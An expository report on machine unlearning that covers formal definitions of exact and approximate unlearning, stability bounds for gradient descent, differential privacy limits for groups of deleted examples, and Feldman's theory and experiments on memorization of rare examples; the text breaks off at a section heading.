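# When Deleting Training Data Approximates Never Having Trained on It

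## What does it mean for a model never to have trained on something?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it resembles the model that training would have produced without some of the data. For example, UK Biobank holds the genetic and medical records of half a million people, and researchers have trained thousands of classifiers on them. Participants may withdraw at any time. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan et al., 2019) reproduces an email asking researchers to stop using the data of participants who had withdrawn. Deleting those participants' rows from a file is quick, but it doesn't remove what the rows contributed to classifiers already trained on them.

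The obvious remedy is to retrain the model without the withdrawn records. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) note in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* that this can take several weeks and cost millions of dollars for a modern deep network, which makes it impractical to repeat each time a few people withdraw their data. Researchers therefore look for shortcuts, and judge them by how close the resulting model is to the one that retraining would have produced.

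Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). They were motivated partly by the "right to be forgotten", which Europe's highest court had recognised and under which Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation later gave people a right to have their personal data erased. On one of their test systems, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining took over a day, while their unlearning method took less than a second.

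### Why the target is a distribution

The training set S consists of the forget set U, which is to be removed, and the retain set S\U, which stays. A training method A turns a dataset into a model. The retrained model A(S\U) is the result of training from scratch on only the retain set.

For neural networks, A is a randomized map. The starting weights and the grouping of examples into small batches are random, and Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) add in *Machine Unlearning* that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. So two runs on identical data end at different weights. "The model that never trained on U" therefore refers to a probability distribution over models, and each retraining draws one model from it.

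Inspecting a model's weights therefore can't establish whether it trained on a particular example, since the same data can produce different weights and different data can produce the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model owner could exploit this. Each step of gradient descent depends only on the average gradient of a batch, so the owner can search for a substitute batch that omits the unwanted example but has almost the same average gradient. After enough substitutions, the owner has a training log that omits the example and ends at essentially the same weights. Cao and Yang had counted unlearning as complete if the result matched any one of the possible retrained systems, a test the owner could pass without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues concluded that unlearning is a property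 of an algorithm, not of a single model.

Exact unlearning requires the output of the unlearning method to have the same probability distribution as the retrained model. Retraining does this trivially, and sometimes a method that needs less computation does too. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an average. Suppose the "model" is the mean of 0, 2, 4 and 3, which is 2.25. The 4 can be deleted by multiplying the mean by four, subtracting 4 and dividing by three. The result is 5/3, exactly the mean of the other three numbers. Cao and Yang's shortcut applies the same idea at a larger scale. They rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depended on a few sums, then subtracted the deleted example's contribution from each sum.

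Training a deep network cannot be reduced to a few fixed sums, because each update depends on all earlier ones. Approximate unlearning requires only that the resulting model be close to the retrained model, by a stated measure. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) stress that several measures are reasonable in *Position*, a paper on how language-model researchers use the word "unlearning". One can compare weights or behaviour, as long as the comparison is with a retrained model.

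### How close is close

The most common measure borrows its form from differential privacy. Write Ā for the unlearning method. It achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set W of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[reference model ∈ W] + δ,

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. For the moment, take the reference to be the retrained model. W can stand for any event one cares about, such as "the model recites this patient's diagnosis". With δ at zero, the arithmetic runs as follows. The last column concerns an observer who sees one model, thinks it equally likely to be the unlearned or the reference model, and tries to tell which.

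| ε | e^ε | Ceiling for an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference | Most that the observer can be sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.1 in a million | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.718 | 2.7 in a million | 73.1% |
| 10 | 22,026 | about 1 in 45 | 99.995% |

With an ε of 0.1, the observer can do little better than guess, while an ε of 10 rules out almost nothing. But ε is only an upper bound, so the method may do better than its guarantee. Sekhari and colleagues assume ε ≤ 1 throughout. It is less clear what a given value means for a real person's data, as Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022) concede in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*.

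The definition is useful only if δ is very small. A method that returns a properly retrained model with probability 1 − δ, and otherwise returns the original model unchanged, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. At δ = 0.01, one deletion request in a hundred would have no effect.

Definitions of unlearning also differ in which forget sets they cover. Sekhari and colleagues require the guarantee to hold for every dataset and every forget set up to a given size. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which reports on a research competition, defines it for one fixed dataset and one fixed forget set. A method that works on ordinary examples but fails on a few unusual ones does not meet the first definition, though it can still meet the second for most forget sets.

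Some recent theory uses Rényi divergence instead. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, compare two distributions P and Q by

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^α], with α > 1,

where E_Q is an average over models drawn from Q. They take the larger of D_α(P‖Q) and D_α(Q‖P) and require it to be at most ε. Where the (ε, δ) version caps the ratio P/Q everywhere apart from an allowance of δ, this one caps an average of the ratio raised to a power, and a larger α makes rare, extreme ratios count for more. The two ε's are on different scales, but a bound of the Rényi kind implies one of the other kind.

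Suppose a shortcut produces weights a distance Δ from the right ones, and we then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 10Δ to both sets of weights. The Rényi divergence between the two models is αΔ²/(2σ²) = α/200, which is 0.25 at α = 50. The standard conversion to ordinary ε adds log(1/δ)/(α − 1). For δ = 0.00001, this gives an ε of about 0.49, so the noise hides the error fairly well.

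### Why the reference often includes an empty request

Adding noise during unlearning causes a problem when the learner is deterministic. If the model is the mean of three numbers, retraining might give 5/3 every time, but an unlearning method that adds noise will almost never give exactly 5/3. The event "the model equals 5/3" then has probability 1 under retraining and 0 under unlearning, and no ε can bound the ratio of those probabilities.

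One solution is to make the learner noisy as well, but then everyone gets a slightly worse model even if no one ever asks for a deletion. Sekhari and colleagues instead compare the unlearned model with the result of running the unlearning method on the retrained model with nothing to delete, Ā(A(S\U), ∅). The unlearned model and the reference then have the same kind of noise, and the learner can stay deterministic. Radić and colleagues use the same reference.

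Because the reference is no longer the retrained model itself, a method that ignored its inputs and always returned a model with every weight at zero would match its reference perfectly. Radić and colleagues therefore also require that, on an empty request, the output stay near the input with high probability. The two conditions together put the unlearned model near the retrained one, which neither does alone.

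### What has to stay fixed

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes the target as closeness to "a suitable retraining procedure", so the target depends heavily on which procedure counts as suitable. All these definitions hold the training method A fixed. In practice, A includes many choices besides the data, and if any of them differs between the original run and the retraining, the comparison mixes the effect of that choice with the effect of the deletion.

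Hyperparameters, the settings that a trainer picks before a run, are the plainest case; Bourtoule and colleagues specify retraining with all of them unchanged. Data order is trickier. It cannot stay literally the same, since removing the forget set leaves holes in the sequence, but the rule that produces it can, whether that rule is a random shuffle or a fixed schedule. Thudi and colleagues cite work in which an attacker who controlled nothing except the order could stall learning altogether, or induce behaviour that the data did not contain. (In a model trained in stages, the order of the stages matters too.)

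We must also choose when retraining stops. If training stops after ten passes through the data, retraining without a tenth of the examples takes a tenth fewer steps. If it stops after a fixed number of steps, the model trains on each remaining example about 11% more often. Both rules are sensible, but they define different retrained models, so anyone who claims that a model is close to the retrained one should specify the rule.

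Trainers usually choose hyperparameters by looking at the data, so keeping the hyperparameters fixed can leak the deleted examples, as Suriyakumar and Wilson proved. In their construction, a trainer estimates an average with either no penalty or an infinite one, which forces the estimate to zero. The trainer chooses between them by cross-validation, predicting each example from a model fitted to the others. In the dataset, n − 1 people have the value −1/n and one person has the value n.

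With the outlier present, cross-validation selects the infinite penalty and the estimate is 0. If the person behind the outlier asks for deletion, the unlearning update leaves the penalty unchanged, so the estimate is still 0. Retraining from scratch would give −1/n, because every remaining value is −1/n and cross-validation would drop the penalty. The two estimates differ by 1/n, but the noise that such methods add to hide their errors is only of order 1/n². With a thousand people, the difference is, constants aside, a thousand times the noise, so anyone who sees the estimate can tell that the data used to include somebody unusual.

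The example is a deliberate worst case, with an outlier that grows with the dataset and only two penalties to choose from. It proves that the guarantee can fail, but it doesn't show how much ordinary tuning reveals. To avoid such failures, either tuning must count as part of A, so that retraining includes tuning again from the start, or the trainer must tune on data that nobody can withdraw. Cao and Yang had already taken the first approach with a related step. After each deletion, their malware detector re-scored its features and selected the best ones again.

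### Two gaps, and a third thing that is neither

The rest of this report uses two distances. Unlearning has to remove the *starting gap*, which is the distance between the original model and the retrained model. The *remaining gap* is the distance between the unlearned model and the retrained model.

In the example of the mean, deleting the 4 moves the right answer from 2.25 to 1.67, a starting gap of 0.58. Deleting the 2 moves it only to 2.33, a gap of 0.08. If someone did nothing in response to either request, the remaining gap would equal the starting gap, which might be tolerable in the second case. Doing nothing is a legitimate form of approximate unlearning whenever the starting gap is small enough. Training with differential privacy keeps that gap small by limiting in advance how much any one example can affect the model.

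A model can still do well on the forget set when the remaining gap is small. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, describe a forget set of two circles and a star, taken from data with several other circles and fewer other stars. The retrained model still recognises the two circles, because it learned what circles look like from the others, but it gets the star wrong. A faithfully unlearned model should do the same. Triantafillou and colleagues would call this "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept, including examples outside the forget set. Most of the theory uses "unlearning" in the older sense, to mean untraining, so a guarantee about a list of documents does not cover their subject if other documents on it remain.

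Suppressing an output also differs from never having trained on the data. A developer can stop a model from answering questions about the forget set by training it to refuse them or by adding a filter. A filter leaves the weights unchanged, so they remain as far as before from those of a model retrained without the forget set. Refusal training can move the model further from that target. Yoon and colleagues observe that a retrained model would often give partly correct answers about the forget set, so a score of zero on such questions may be a sign of distance from it. They also describe a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics. If those solutions taught the model to reason through other hard problems, and a model without them could not do so, their influence remains even after the original problems are blocked.

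Researchers can seldom check any of this directly for large language models, because full retraining is generally infeasible and outside auditors lack the data to attempt it. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, accept that the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference there and substitute a looser goal, that the model should no longer memorize the content of the forget set and should preserve everything else. A model can meet that goal and still differ from the retrained model. It may perform worse on a subject than a model never trained on the documents, or it may keep a skill it could have learned only from those documents.

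## How much can removing a few examples change a trained model?

Doing nothing is enough when the starting gap is small, and algorithmic stability theory bounds this gap before anyone makes a deletion request. Bousquet and Elisseeff gave the theory its standard form in *Stability and Generalization* (2002), although they wanted to predict how well a model would do on new data.

The loss f(w, z) of a model with weights w on an example z grows as the prediction gets worse. A training method has *uniform stability* s if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any test example z by at most s. So s caps the starting gap, measured in loss, for a forget set of one. Bousquet and Elisseeff call a method stable when s falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. This definition is useful only if the loss can take intermediate values. If the loss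 only counts right and wrong answers, s can only be 0 or 1, and a method with s = 0 returns the same classifier whatever the data.

### How far the minimum moves

Suppose training finds the weights ŵ that minimize the average loss over all n examples, and we then remove m of those examples. If the loss meets two conditions, we can bound how far the minimizing weights move.

The loss is *L-Lipschitz* if moving the weights by one unit never changes the loss on any example by more than L. An example's gradient, the vector pointing in the direction its loss rises fastest, then has length at most L, which limits how hard any one example can pull on the weights. The loss is *μ-strongly convex* if it curves upwards with curvature at least μ everywhere and in every direction. Its slope then grows by at least μ for every unit of distance from the minimum.

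At ŵ the gradients of all n examples sum to zero, since otherwise a small step would lower the average loss. The retained gradients must therefore sum to minus the deleted ones:

Σ_{z ∈ S\U} ∇f(ŵ, z) = − Σ_{z ∈ U} ∇f(ŵ, z).

The right-hand side has length at most mL, so at ŵ the average loss on the retain set has a slope of at most mL/(n − m). Strong convexity makes the same slope at least μ times the distance from ŵ to the retrained minimum ŵ′. Hence

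‖ŵ − ŵ′‖ ≤ mL / (μ(n − m)).

*Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, 2026) uses the same bound with an extra factor of two. We can check the bound without that factor on the mean of 0, 2, 4 and 3, which minimises the average of ½(w − z)², a loss with μ = 1. At the mean, 2.25, the example 4 has a gradient of length 1.75. Dividing by 3 gives 0.58, which equals the starting gap from deleting the 4.

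The figures below are for L = 1 and a million examples. Because L = 1, they also cap the change in loss on any example.

| μ | Largest shift, 1 example removed | Largest shift, 10,000 removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 10.1 |
| 0 | no bound | no bound |

With μ = 0.1, deleting one example hardly changes the weights, and deleting 1% of the data moves them by at most about a tenth of a unit. (L = 1 and μ = 0.1 can both hold only in a region at most 20 units wide, because the slope would exceed L somewhere in a wider one.) As μ approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, because without curvature a few deletions can change the result substantially. For example, the median minimises the average of |w − z|, which has no curvature between data points. If 500,001 people have the value 0 and 500,000 have the value 1, the median is 0. Deleting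 two of the zeros changes it to 1.

The usual fix is to add a penalty on large weights, such as (μ/2)w², which gives the loss the curvature it lacked. With μ = 0.1, the same two withdrawals move the estimate from 0 to 0.00001. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that a large family of penalised methods, including support vector machines, has uniform stability of this kind. In the notation used here, their bound is L²/(μn). The penalised estimate doesn't fit the training data as well as it could, and Bousquet and Elisseeff argue that a stable method must depart significantly from minimising training error alone.

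### Stability of stochastic gradient descent

Few large models reach a minimum. Their training stops after some number of steps of stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly picks a random example and moves the weights slightly against its gradient. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) analysed how fast the weights from two such runs drift apart when the runs make the same random choices on datasets that differ in one replaced example.

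At each step, with probability 1 − 1/n, both runs pick an example that the datasets share. If the loss is convex and *β-smooth*, meaning that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, and the step size is at most 2/β, such a step never pushes the two runs further apart. With probability 1/n they pick the example that differs, and the distance can then grow by up to 2αL, where α is the step size. Adding this up over T steps and multiplying by L gives

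s ≤ (2L²/n) · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T).

With a constant step size, the bound is 2L²α times the number of passes through the data. At L = 1 and α = 0.01, ten passes give 0.2, however many examples there are. More data lowers the bound only if the step size also shrinks. With steps of size 1/√n, an example given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the bound after a fixed number of passes also falls like 1/√n. Under strong convexity, the bound no longer depends on training time, because every shared step brings the two runs closer together. It becomes 2L²/(μn), or 0.00002 for the million examples above. *Stability of SGD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) constructs losses that reach both bounds up to constant factors, so neither bound can be improved by more than a constant factor without further assumptions.

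Neural networks have non-convex losses, with ridges as well as bowls. Two runs on opposite sides of a ridge move apart even when they train on the same example, and each shared step can multiply their distance by up to 1 + αβ. Hardt and colleagues obtained a bound by making the steps shrink quickly, with α_t ≤ c/t at step t. The runs stay identical until the differing example first comes up, which usually takes a large part of the first pass, and by then the steps are tiny. For losses between 0 and 1, their result is, constants aside,

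s ≲ T^(βc/(βc + 1)) / n.

The result depends heavily on the constant c. With L = 1, β = 10, a million examples and ten passes, the full formula gives 0.003 when c = 0.1 and 2.7 when c = 1. The second value is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

Even in the good case, the step sizes must shrink like 1/t, and Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) say in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* that practitioners rarely use such steps because they make training too slow. With c = 0.1, all ten million step sizes add up to about 1.7, whereas constant steps of 0.01 would add up to 100,000. In their own test on an image classifier, steps that shrank like 1/√t trained faster and gave better accuracy. If the steps stay constant, the multiplications compound. A factor of 1.001 per step, repeated 100,000 times, is about 10⁴³. Zhang and colleagues proved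 that for some smooth non-convex losses, the instability does grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Ma and colleagues proved stability with 1/√t step sizes for certain networks in which only the direction of the weight vector affects the classification. But they assume noisy labels and a training loss that never falls below half of the best loss achievable on new data. A network trained until it fits every label, including the noisy ones, violates the assumption about training loss, and its owner has the most reason to worry about deletion.

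In practice, the weights of networks trained on nearly identical data diverge less than the exponential bound allows. Hardt and colleagues trained image classifiers and a small language model in pairs that shared a random seed and differed in one randomly chosen example, and measured the distance between the weights during training. The distance grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps, and they called their bounds pessimistic. It grew much faster when the swapped example appeared at the very start of training. The experiment is reassuring about typical examples but is weaker evidence about unusual ones, because a random swap seldom picks them.

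### Unlearning by doing nothing

A deterministic learner still needs added noise before a small shift in the model counts as (ε, δ)-unlearning. Noise with a standard deviation ten times the shift gave an ε of about 0.49. An owner who knows the largest possible shift can add the noise once, when training ends, and then leave the model unchanged for every deletion request that the calculation covered.

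For a single deletion at μ = 0.1, the noise on each weight would have a standard deviation of 0.0001. In a model with 10,000 weights, this noise moves the weight vector by about 0.01, which is harmless. To cover 10,000 deletions, the noise would have to move the vector by about 101, five times the width of the whole region in which the weights can lie, which would make the model useless.

This is a simple case of differential privacy. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if its outputs on any two datasets that differ in one example satisfy the inequality that defines (ε, δ)-unlearning, with the original model in place of the unlearned one. Regehr and colleagues write that a method private enough to hide any possible forget set needs no update when a deletion request arrives. There is no useful bound on the total shift for neural networks, so developers limit each example's influence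 during training. At every step, they shorten each example's gradient if it exceeds a fixed length and add noise to the batch average.

The protection weakens quickly for groups of examples. If m examples are removed one at a time, each removal can multiply the probability of an event by up to e^ε, so together they can multiply it by up to e^(mε). The δ terms also add up, and each later removal can multiply the earlier terms by up to e^ε, giving a total of up to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((m−1)ε)). *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) bounds this total by δe^(mε)/(e^ε − 1).

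Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma*, a language model with a billion parameters, has a published guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The guarantee for larger groups of sequences, calculated from those two numbers alone, is as follows.

| Sequences removed | ε | Largest factor, e^ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
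| 2 | 4 | 55 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 10 | 22,026 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million | 0.008 |
| 13 | 26 | 196 billion | above 1 |

For five removed sequences, the guarantee already rules out very little, and for thirteen it rules out nothing. A book of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 sequences. These limits are upper bounds on how much the model can change, and a direct analysis of the noise might lower them, but the published guarantee doesn't cover removing a book, let alone a subject.

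An owner who wants a total ε of 1 for 10,000 deletions can instead train with an ε of 0.0001 per example, but the model will be much less accurate. Regehr and colleagues compared private training with retraining for smooth, strongly convex losses. Ignoring constants and logarithms, retraining without m examples adds an error of (m/n)², while private training adds d²m²/(ε²n²), where d is the number of weights. For a model with 100 weights and ε = 1, private training adds 10,000 times as much error. It has to hide every possible forget set in advance, while retraining only has to leave out the requested one.

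Training for privacy also lowers the performance of language models. According to the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025), the private model scores about as well as GPT-2, a much older model of similar size. Google Research's announcement of the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, adds that the noise added for privacy makes training less steady and requires much larger batches and more computation.

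A model can also be trained so that most deletion requests require no change to it. In *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability*, Ullah, Mai and colleagues (2021) trained models so that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most ρ. Ignoring a request would then give (0, ρ)-unlearning, which has the usual weakness of a large δ. They made the unlearning exact by adding a check that detects when the model needs to change and retraining only then, on roughly a fraction ρ of requests. Here too the bound grows with the number of examples removed, so at ρ = 0.001, a hundred deletions can change the probability of an outcome by up to 0.1.

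### Worst cases, averages and actual examples

All the bounds so far use one number, L, for the strongest pull any example could have. This cap is needed because a single outlier could otherwise shift the result by any amount, but it makes the bounds treat every example as if it had the maximum pull. For the mean of four numbers between 0 and 4, L is 4 and the bound on the shift is 1.33, while removing the 4 actually shifts the mean by 0.58 and removing the 2 shifts it by 0.08. Ullah and colleagues make the same point about their own method, where the deletions that take the most computation are those of examples with unusually large gradients.

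For a deep network, however, a small gradient on an example at the end of training is poor evidence that the example had little influence. The gradient may be small because the network memorized the example. The derivation for convex losses divides the gradient by μ, the lower bound on curvature. Where the curvature is close to zero, removing an example with a tiny gradient can still shift the parameters a lot.

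An average, by contrast, can hide a large change in an individual prediction. Bousquet and Elisseeff also define *hypothesis stability*, which averages the change in loss over random training sets and random test examples. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new case the label of the most similar training example. With a million training examples, removing one changes the prediction for a random new case with probability at most one in a million, the chance that the removed example was the nearest. But if the removed example had a different label from its neighbours, the prediction for that example changes from right to wrong.

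The gap between training and test accuracy measures how large such changes are on average. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that the expected difference between a model's error on new data and on its training data equals the average change in loss on an example when that example replaces another in the training set. If a network classifies all of its training images correctly and 90% of new ones, being in the training set raises an image's chance of correct classification by ten percentage points on average, so the network's instability is not just an artefact of loose proofs.

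The ten-point average could come from every image gaining a little from its own presence in the training set, or from one image in ten depending on it entirely. The memorization score can distinguish these cases because it is measured separately for each example. In the second case, leaving the model unchanged after a request to delete a single image is harmless for nine requests out of ten and fails completely for the tenth.

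## Why do models memorize rare examples, and how large a gap does that leave?

Image classifiers often label 95 to 100% of their training images correctly but only 50 to 80% of new ones. Some of what they fit looks useless, such as mislabelled images and images that show nothing recognisable. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a learner may have to memorize labels, including useless ones, to reach the best accuracy its data allow. Classical learning theory instead treats this memorization as overfitting, which better tuning should prevent, so that no prediction depends on a single training image.

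### Rare kinds and singletons

Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, or kinds. Pictures of birds divide by species, angle, distance and background, so a heron in flight seen from below might be its own kind. The kinds need not match categories that people would name, because they depend on which images the network represents as similar. In many image and text collections, a few kinds are very common, but the many rare kinds, called the long tail, together make up a sizable share of the data. Under Zipf's law, the standard mathematical example, the hundredth most common kind is a hundredth as frequent as the most common one.

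A training set from such a mixture has many examples of the common kinds, none of some rare kinds, and exactly one, called a singleton, of many other rare kinds. If nothing else in the data indicates a singleton's label, the learner can either memorize the label or ignore it and guess. If it memorizes the label, it will probably classify other examples of that kind correctly.

Memorizing a rare example's label helps if its kind makes up about 1/n of all cases, where n is the number of training examples, because accuracy then rises by up to 1/n. If the kind is far rarer, the label will almost never matter again. But it's impossible to tell from one example how common its kind is. Feldman illustrates this difficulty with a mixture of rare and far rarer kinds. When n = 10,000, half of all cases come from 5,000 kinds that each have a frequency of one in 10,000, and the other half come from 50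 million kinds that each have a frequency of one in 100 million.

The training set will contain about 1,840 singletons from the more common kinds and almost 5,000 from the rarer ones. Memorizing the 1,840 labels gives the right answer for 18.4% of all future cases, while memorizing the other 5,000 does so for only 0.005%. A learner would skip the 5,000 if it could tell the two groups apart, but it can't, because every example in both groups is a single case unlike anything else in the data. So it has to memorize all 6,840, even though almost three quarters of them bring no real benefit.

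The same argument applies to wrong labels. If a singleton's given label is more likely to be right than any other label, memorizing it is the best choice, even though some such labels are wrong. But when a mislabelled example has a hundred correctly labelled neighbours, the model can learn the right label from them, and memorizing the wrong one can only do harm.

### What an unfitted singleton costs

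The learner does not know the frequency p of any particular kind, but we can describe how frequencies are spread. In Feldman's model, each kind draws its frequency at random from a fixed list, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. A kind with frequency p appears exactly once among n examples with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). The expected frequency of a kind that has appeared once is therefore the average of p, weighted by that probability:

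τ₁ = E[p²(1 − p)^(n−1)] / E[p(1 − p)^(n−1)].

A model's error is the sum, over all kinds, of each kind's frequency times the chance that the model gets it wrong. Each singleton that the model misclassifies therefore adds τ₁ to the expected error. Kinds that are missing from the training data add to the error as well, but even the best learner cannot avoid that part. Hence

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of misclassified singletons).

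"Best achievable" means the best any learning algorithm could do with the same data, which may be far from perfect. The full theorem has similar terms for kinds with two, three or more examples.

Feldman's main numerical example uses Zipf's law with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, which makes τ₁ about 0.47/n, five times the frequency of the rarest kind. About 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, are singletons. A learner that ignores their labels and guesses among ten equally common classes gets nine tenths of them wrong, which adds 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. The best achievable error is about 15%, so this learner's error is 22%.

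Feldman also proved that ignoring the singletons barely increases error, however many there are, if every kind is either much more common or much rarer than 1/n. Dataset size matters because it determines which kinds have frequencies near 1/n. The next table applies the formula to Zipf's law with the number of kinds fixed at 50,000.

| Training examples | Singletons | Share of the training set | Accuracy lost by guessing on them |
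|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 8,500 | 17% | 7 points |
| 500,000 | 12,000 | 2.4% | 3 points |
| 5 million | about 7 | almost none | about 0.001 points |

With ten times as much data, a random deletion request is less likely to concern a singleton (the only example of its kind), but there are more singletons in total. Singletons disappear only when the data cover every kind many times over. Real collections may never reach that point, since larger collections usually include new kinds.

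### The memorization score and the starting gap

Feldman measures memorization by comparing models trained with and without an example. For a training method A and an example i with input x and label y, the *memorization score* is

mem(i) = Pr[model trained on S predicts y for x] − Pr[model trained on S without i predicts y for x].

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. A score near 1 means the model gets the label right only because it trained on that example. A score near 0 usually means the other data were enough for the model to get the label right, although it can also mean the model gets it wrong with or without the example.

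The average score over the training set equals, in expectation, the generalization gap (test error minus training error). This matches Bousquet and Elisseeff's result for the average change in loss.

The score also limits what an owner can achieve by ignoring a deletion request. Suppose that models predict a label correctly with probability 0.95 if they trained on the example and 0.05 if they did not. If the owner does nothing, the original model plays the part of the unlearned model, and the reference is simply the retrained model. Taking the event "the model predicts this label", (ε, δ)-unlearning requires

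0.95 ≤ e^ε × 0.05 + δ.

With δ = 0, e^ε must be at least 19, so ε must be at least ln 19, or about 2.9. An observer who at first thinks the two models equally likely and then sees the correct prediction can be 95% sure that the model trained on the example.

The inequality must also hold for wrong predictions and in both directions, which gives the minimum values below. The last column shows the smallest δ that keeps ε at 1.

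| Correct with the example | Correct without it | Score | Smallest ε if δ = 0 | Smallest δ if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 2.3 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 4.5 | 0.87 |

In the last row, the retrained model is wrong 90 times as often as the original, so ε is larger there even though the score is slightly lower. A δ of 0.81 provides no guarantee. These figures are lower limits because they come from a single prediction, and other behaviour of the model might reveal a larger difference.

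If a learner in the Zipf example comes within one percentage point of the best achievable accuracy, Feldman's inequality implies that it misclassifies at most about 1,060 of the 8,500 singletons on average, so it gets at least 87% of them right. Without the examples, it would get 10% right by guessing. The average score on singletons is therefore at least 0.77, and for at least one of them, doing nothing requires an ε of 2.2 or more. So a learner this close to the best accuracy can't also be stable on its singletons.

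An owner can cap the scores, for example with differential privacy or strong regularization, but this lowers accuracy. If no score may exceed 0.5, accuracy in the same example falls by at least 0.47 × 0.17 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 3.2 points. Feldman calculates that such a cap would affect groups unequally. In a dataset of 60,000 examples, five sixths from one group and one sixth from another, with 5,000 kinds in each group, the cap lowers accuracy by 1.5 points for the larger group and 3.5 points for the smaller one.

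Deleting one singleton in the Zipf example lowers overall accuracy by less than one case in 100,000, but it lowers the chance of a correct prediction on the deleted example by about 0.9. Comparing overall test accuracy before and after a deletion is therefore almost useless for checking whether the deletion worked. The per-example score can also miss a large gap, since two nearly identical photographs can each score close to 0 even though deleting both would leave one.

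### Feldman and Zhang's experiments

Measuring the scores directly would require retraining the model many times without each example, which for 50,000 examples means millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a random 70% of the training images for each network. Each image was in the training data of about 1,400 networks and missing from about 600, so they could compute a score for every image from the same 2,000 runs. They did the same with 4,000 networks each for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

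About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a score of at least 0.3. The highest-scoring images were a mixture of unusual views, ambiguous pictures and labelling errors, as the theory predicts. Removing the 32% and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized images therefore contributed modestly more to accuracy than random ones, even with the labelling errors among them. The loss was about 0.11/n per memorized image removed, roughly a quarter of the 0.47/n in the Zipf example, although the comparison is rough because many of these images were probably not singletons.

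Training on 70% subsets probably inflates some scores. If an image has one close twin, and either is enough for the network to learn the label, removing just one of them from the full dataset changes nothing. But the twin is missing from 30% of the training subsets, so an image that would score 0.9 without a twin still scores about 0.27. The scores best describe a somewhat smaller dataset, in which more examples have no close twin.

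Feldman and Zhang's stronger evidence comes from pairing training images with the test images they affect. If memorizing a singleton helps with the rest of its kind, the network should get some test images right largely because of one training image. They looked for training images with a score of at least 0.25 that raised accuracy on some test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of those test images depended strongly on only one training image. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 pairs and MNIST only 35, which fits the theory because handwritten digits vary little and each has thousands of examples.

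They then removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for 2.4 of the 2.5 points lost overall. Memorizing those training images therefore helped almost exclusively on the test images paired with them, which is hard to explain if memorization is just a by-product of sloppy training. However, part of the effect comes from how people collected the images. Where the influence was above 40 points, the two images were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. More than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of those contained similar images from different sessions.

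*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) repeated the removal test on three language tasks, starting from a pretrained language model. On each task, removing the most memorized training examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. These examples also tended to be atypical. In sentences from negative film reviews, positive phrases made up 36% of the phrases in the most memorized tenth, compared with 23% overall and 15% in the least memorized tenth.

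Zheng and Jiang estimated their scores without retraining. They used influence functions, which use the gradients and curvature of the loss at the trained weights to estimate the effect of removing an example. In *SoK*, a survey of research on memorization, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) warn that such estimates agree poorly with retraining in deep networks, and they prefer retraining where computing power allows. The individual scores are therefore doubtful, but the accuracy comparison is more reliable, because poor scores would make the "most memorized" set more like a random one and so hide a difference rather than create one.

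### Memorizing the rest of the example

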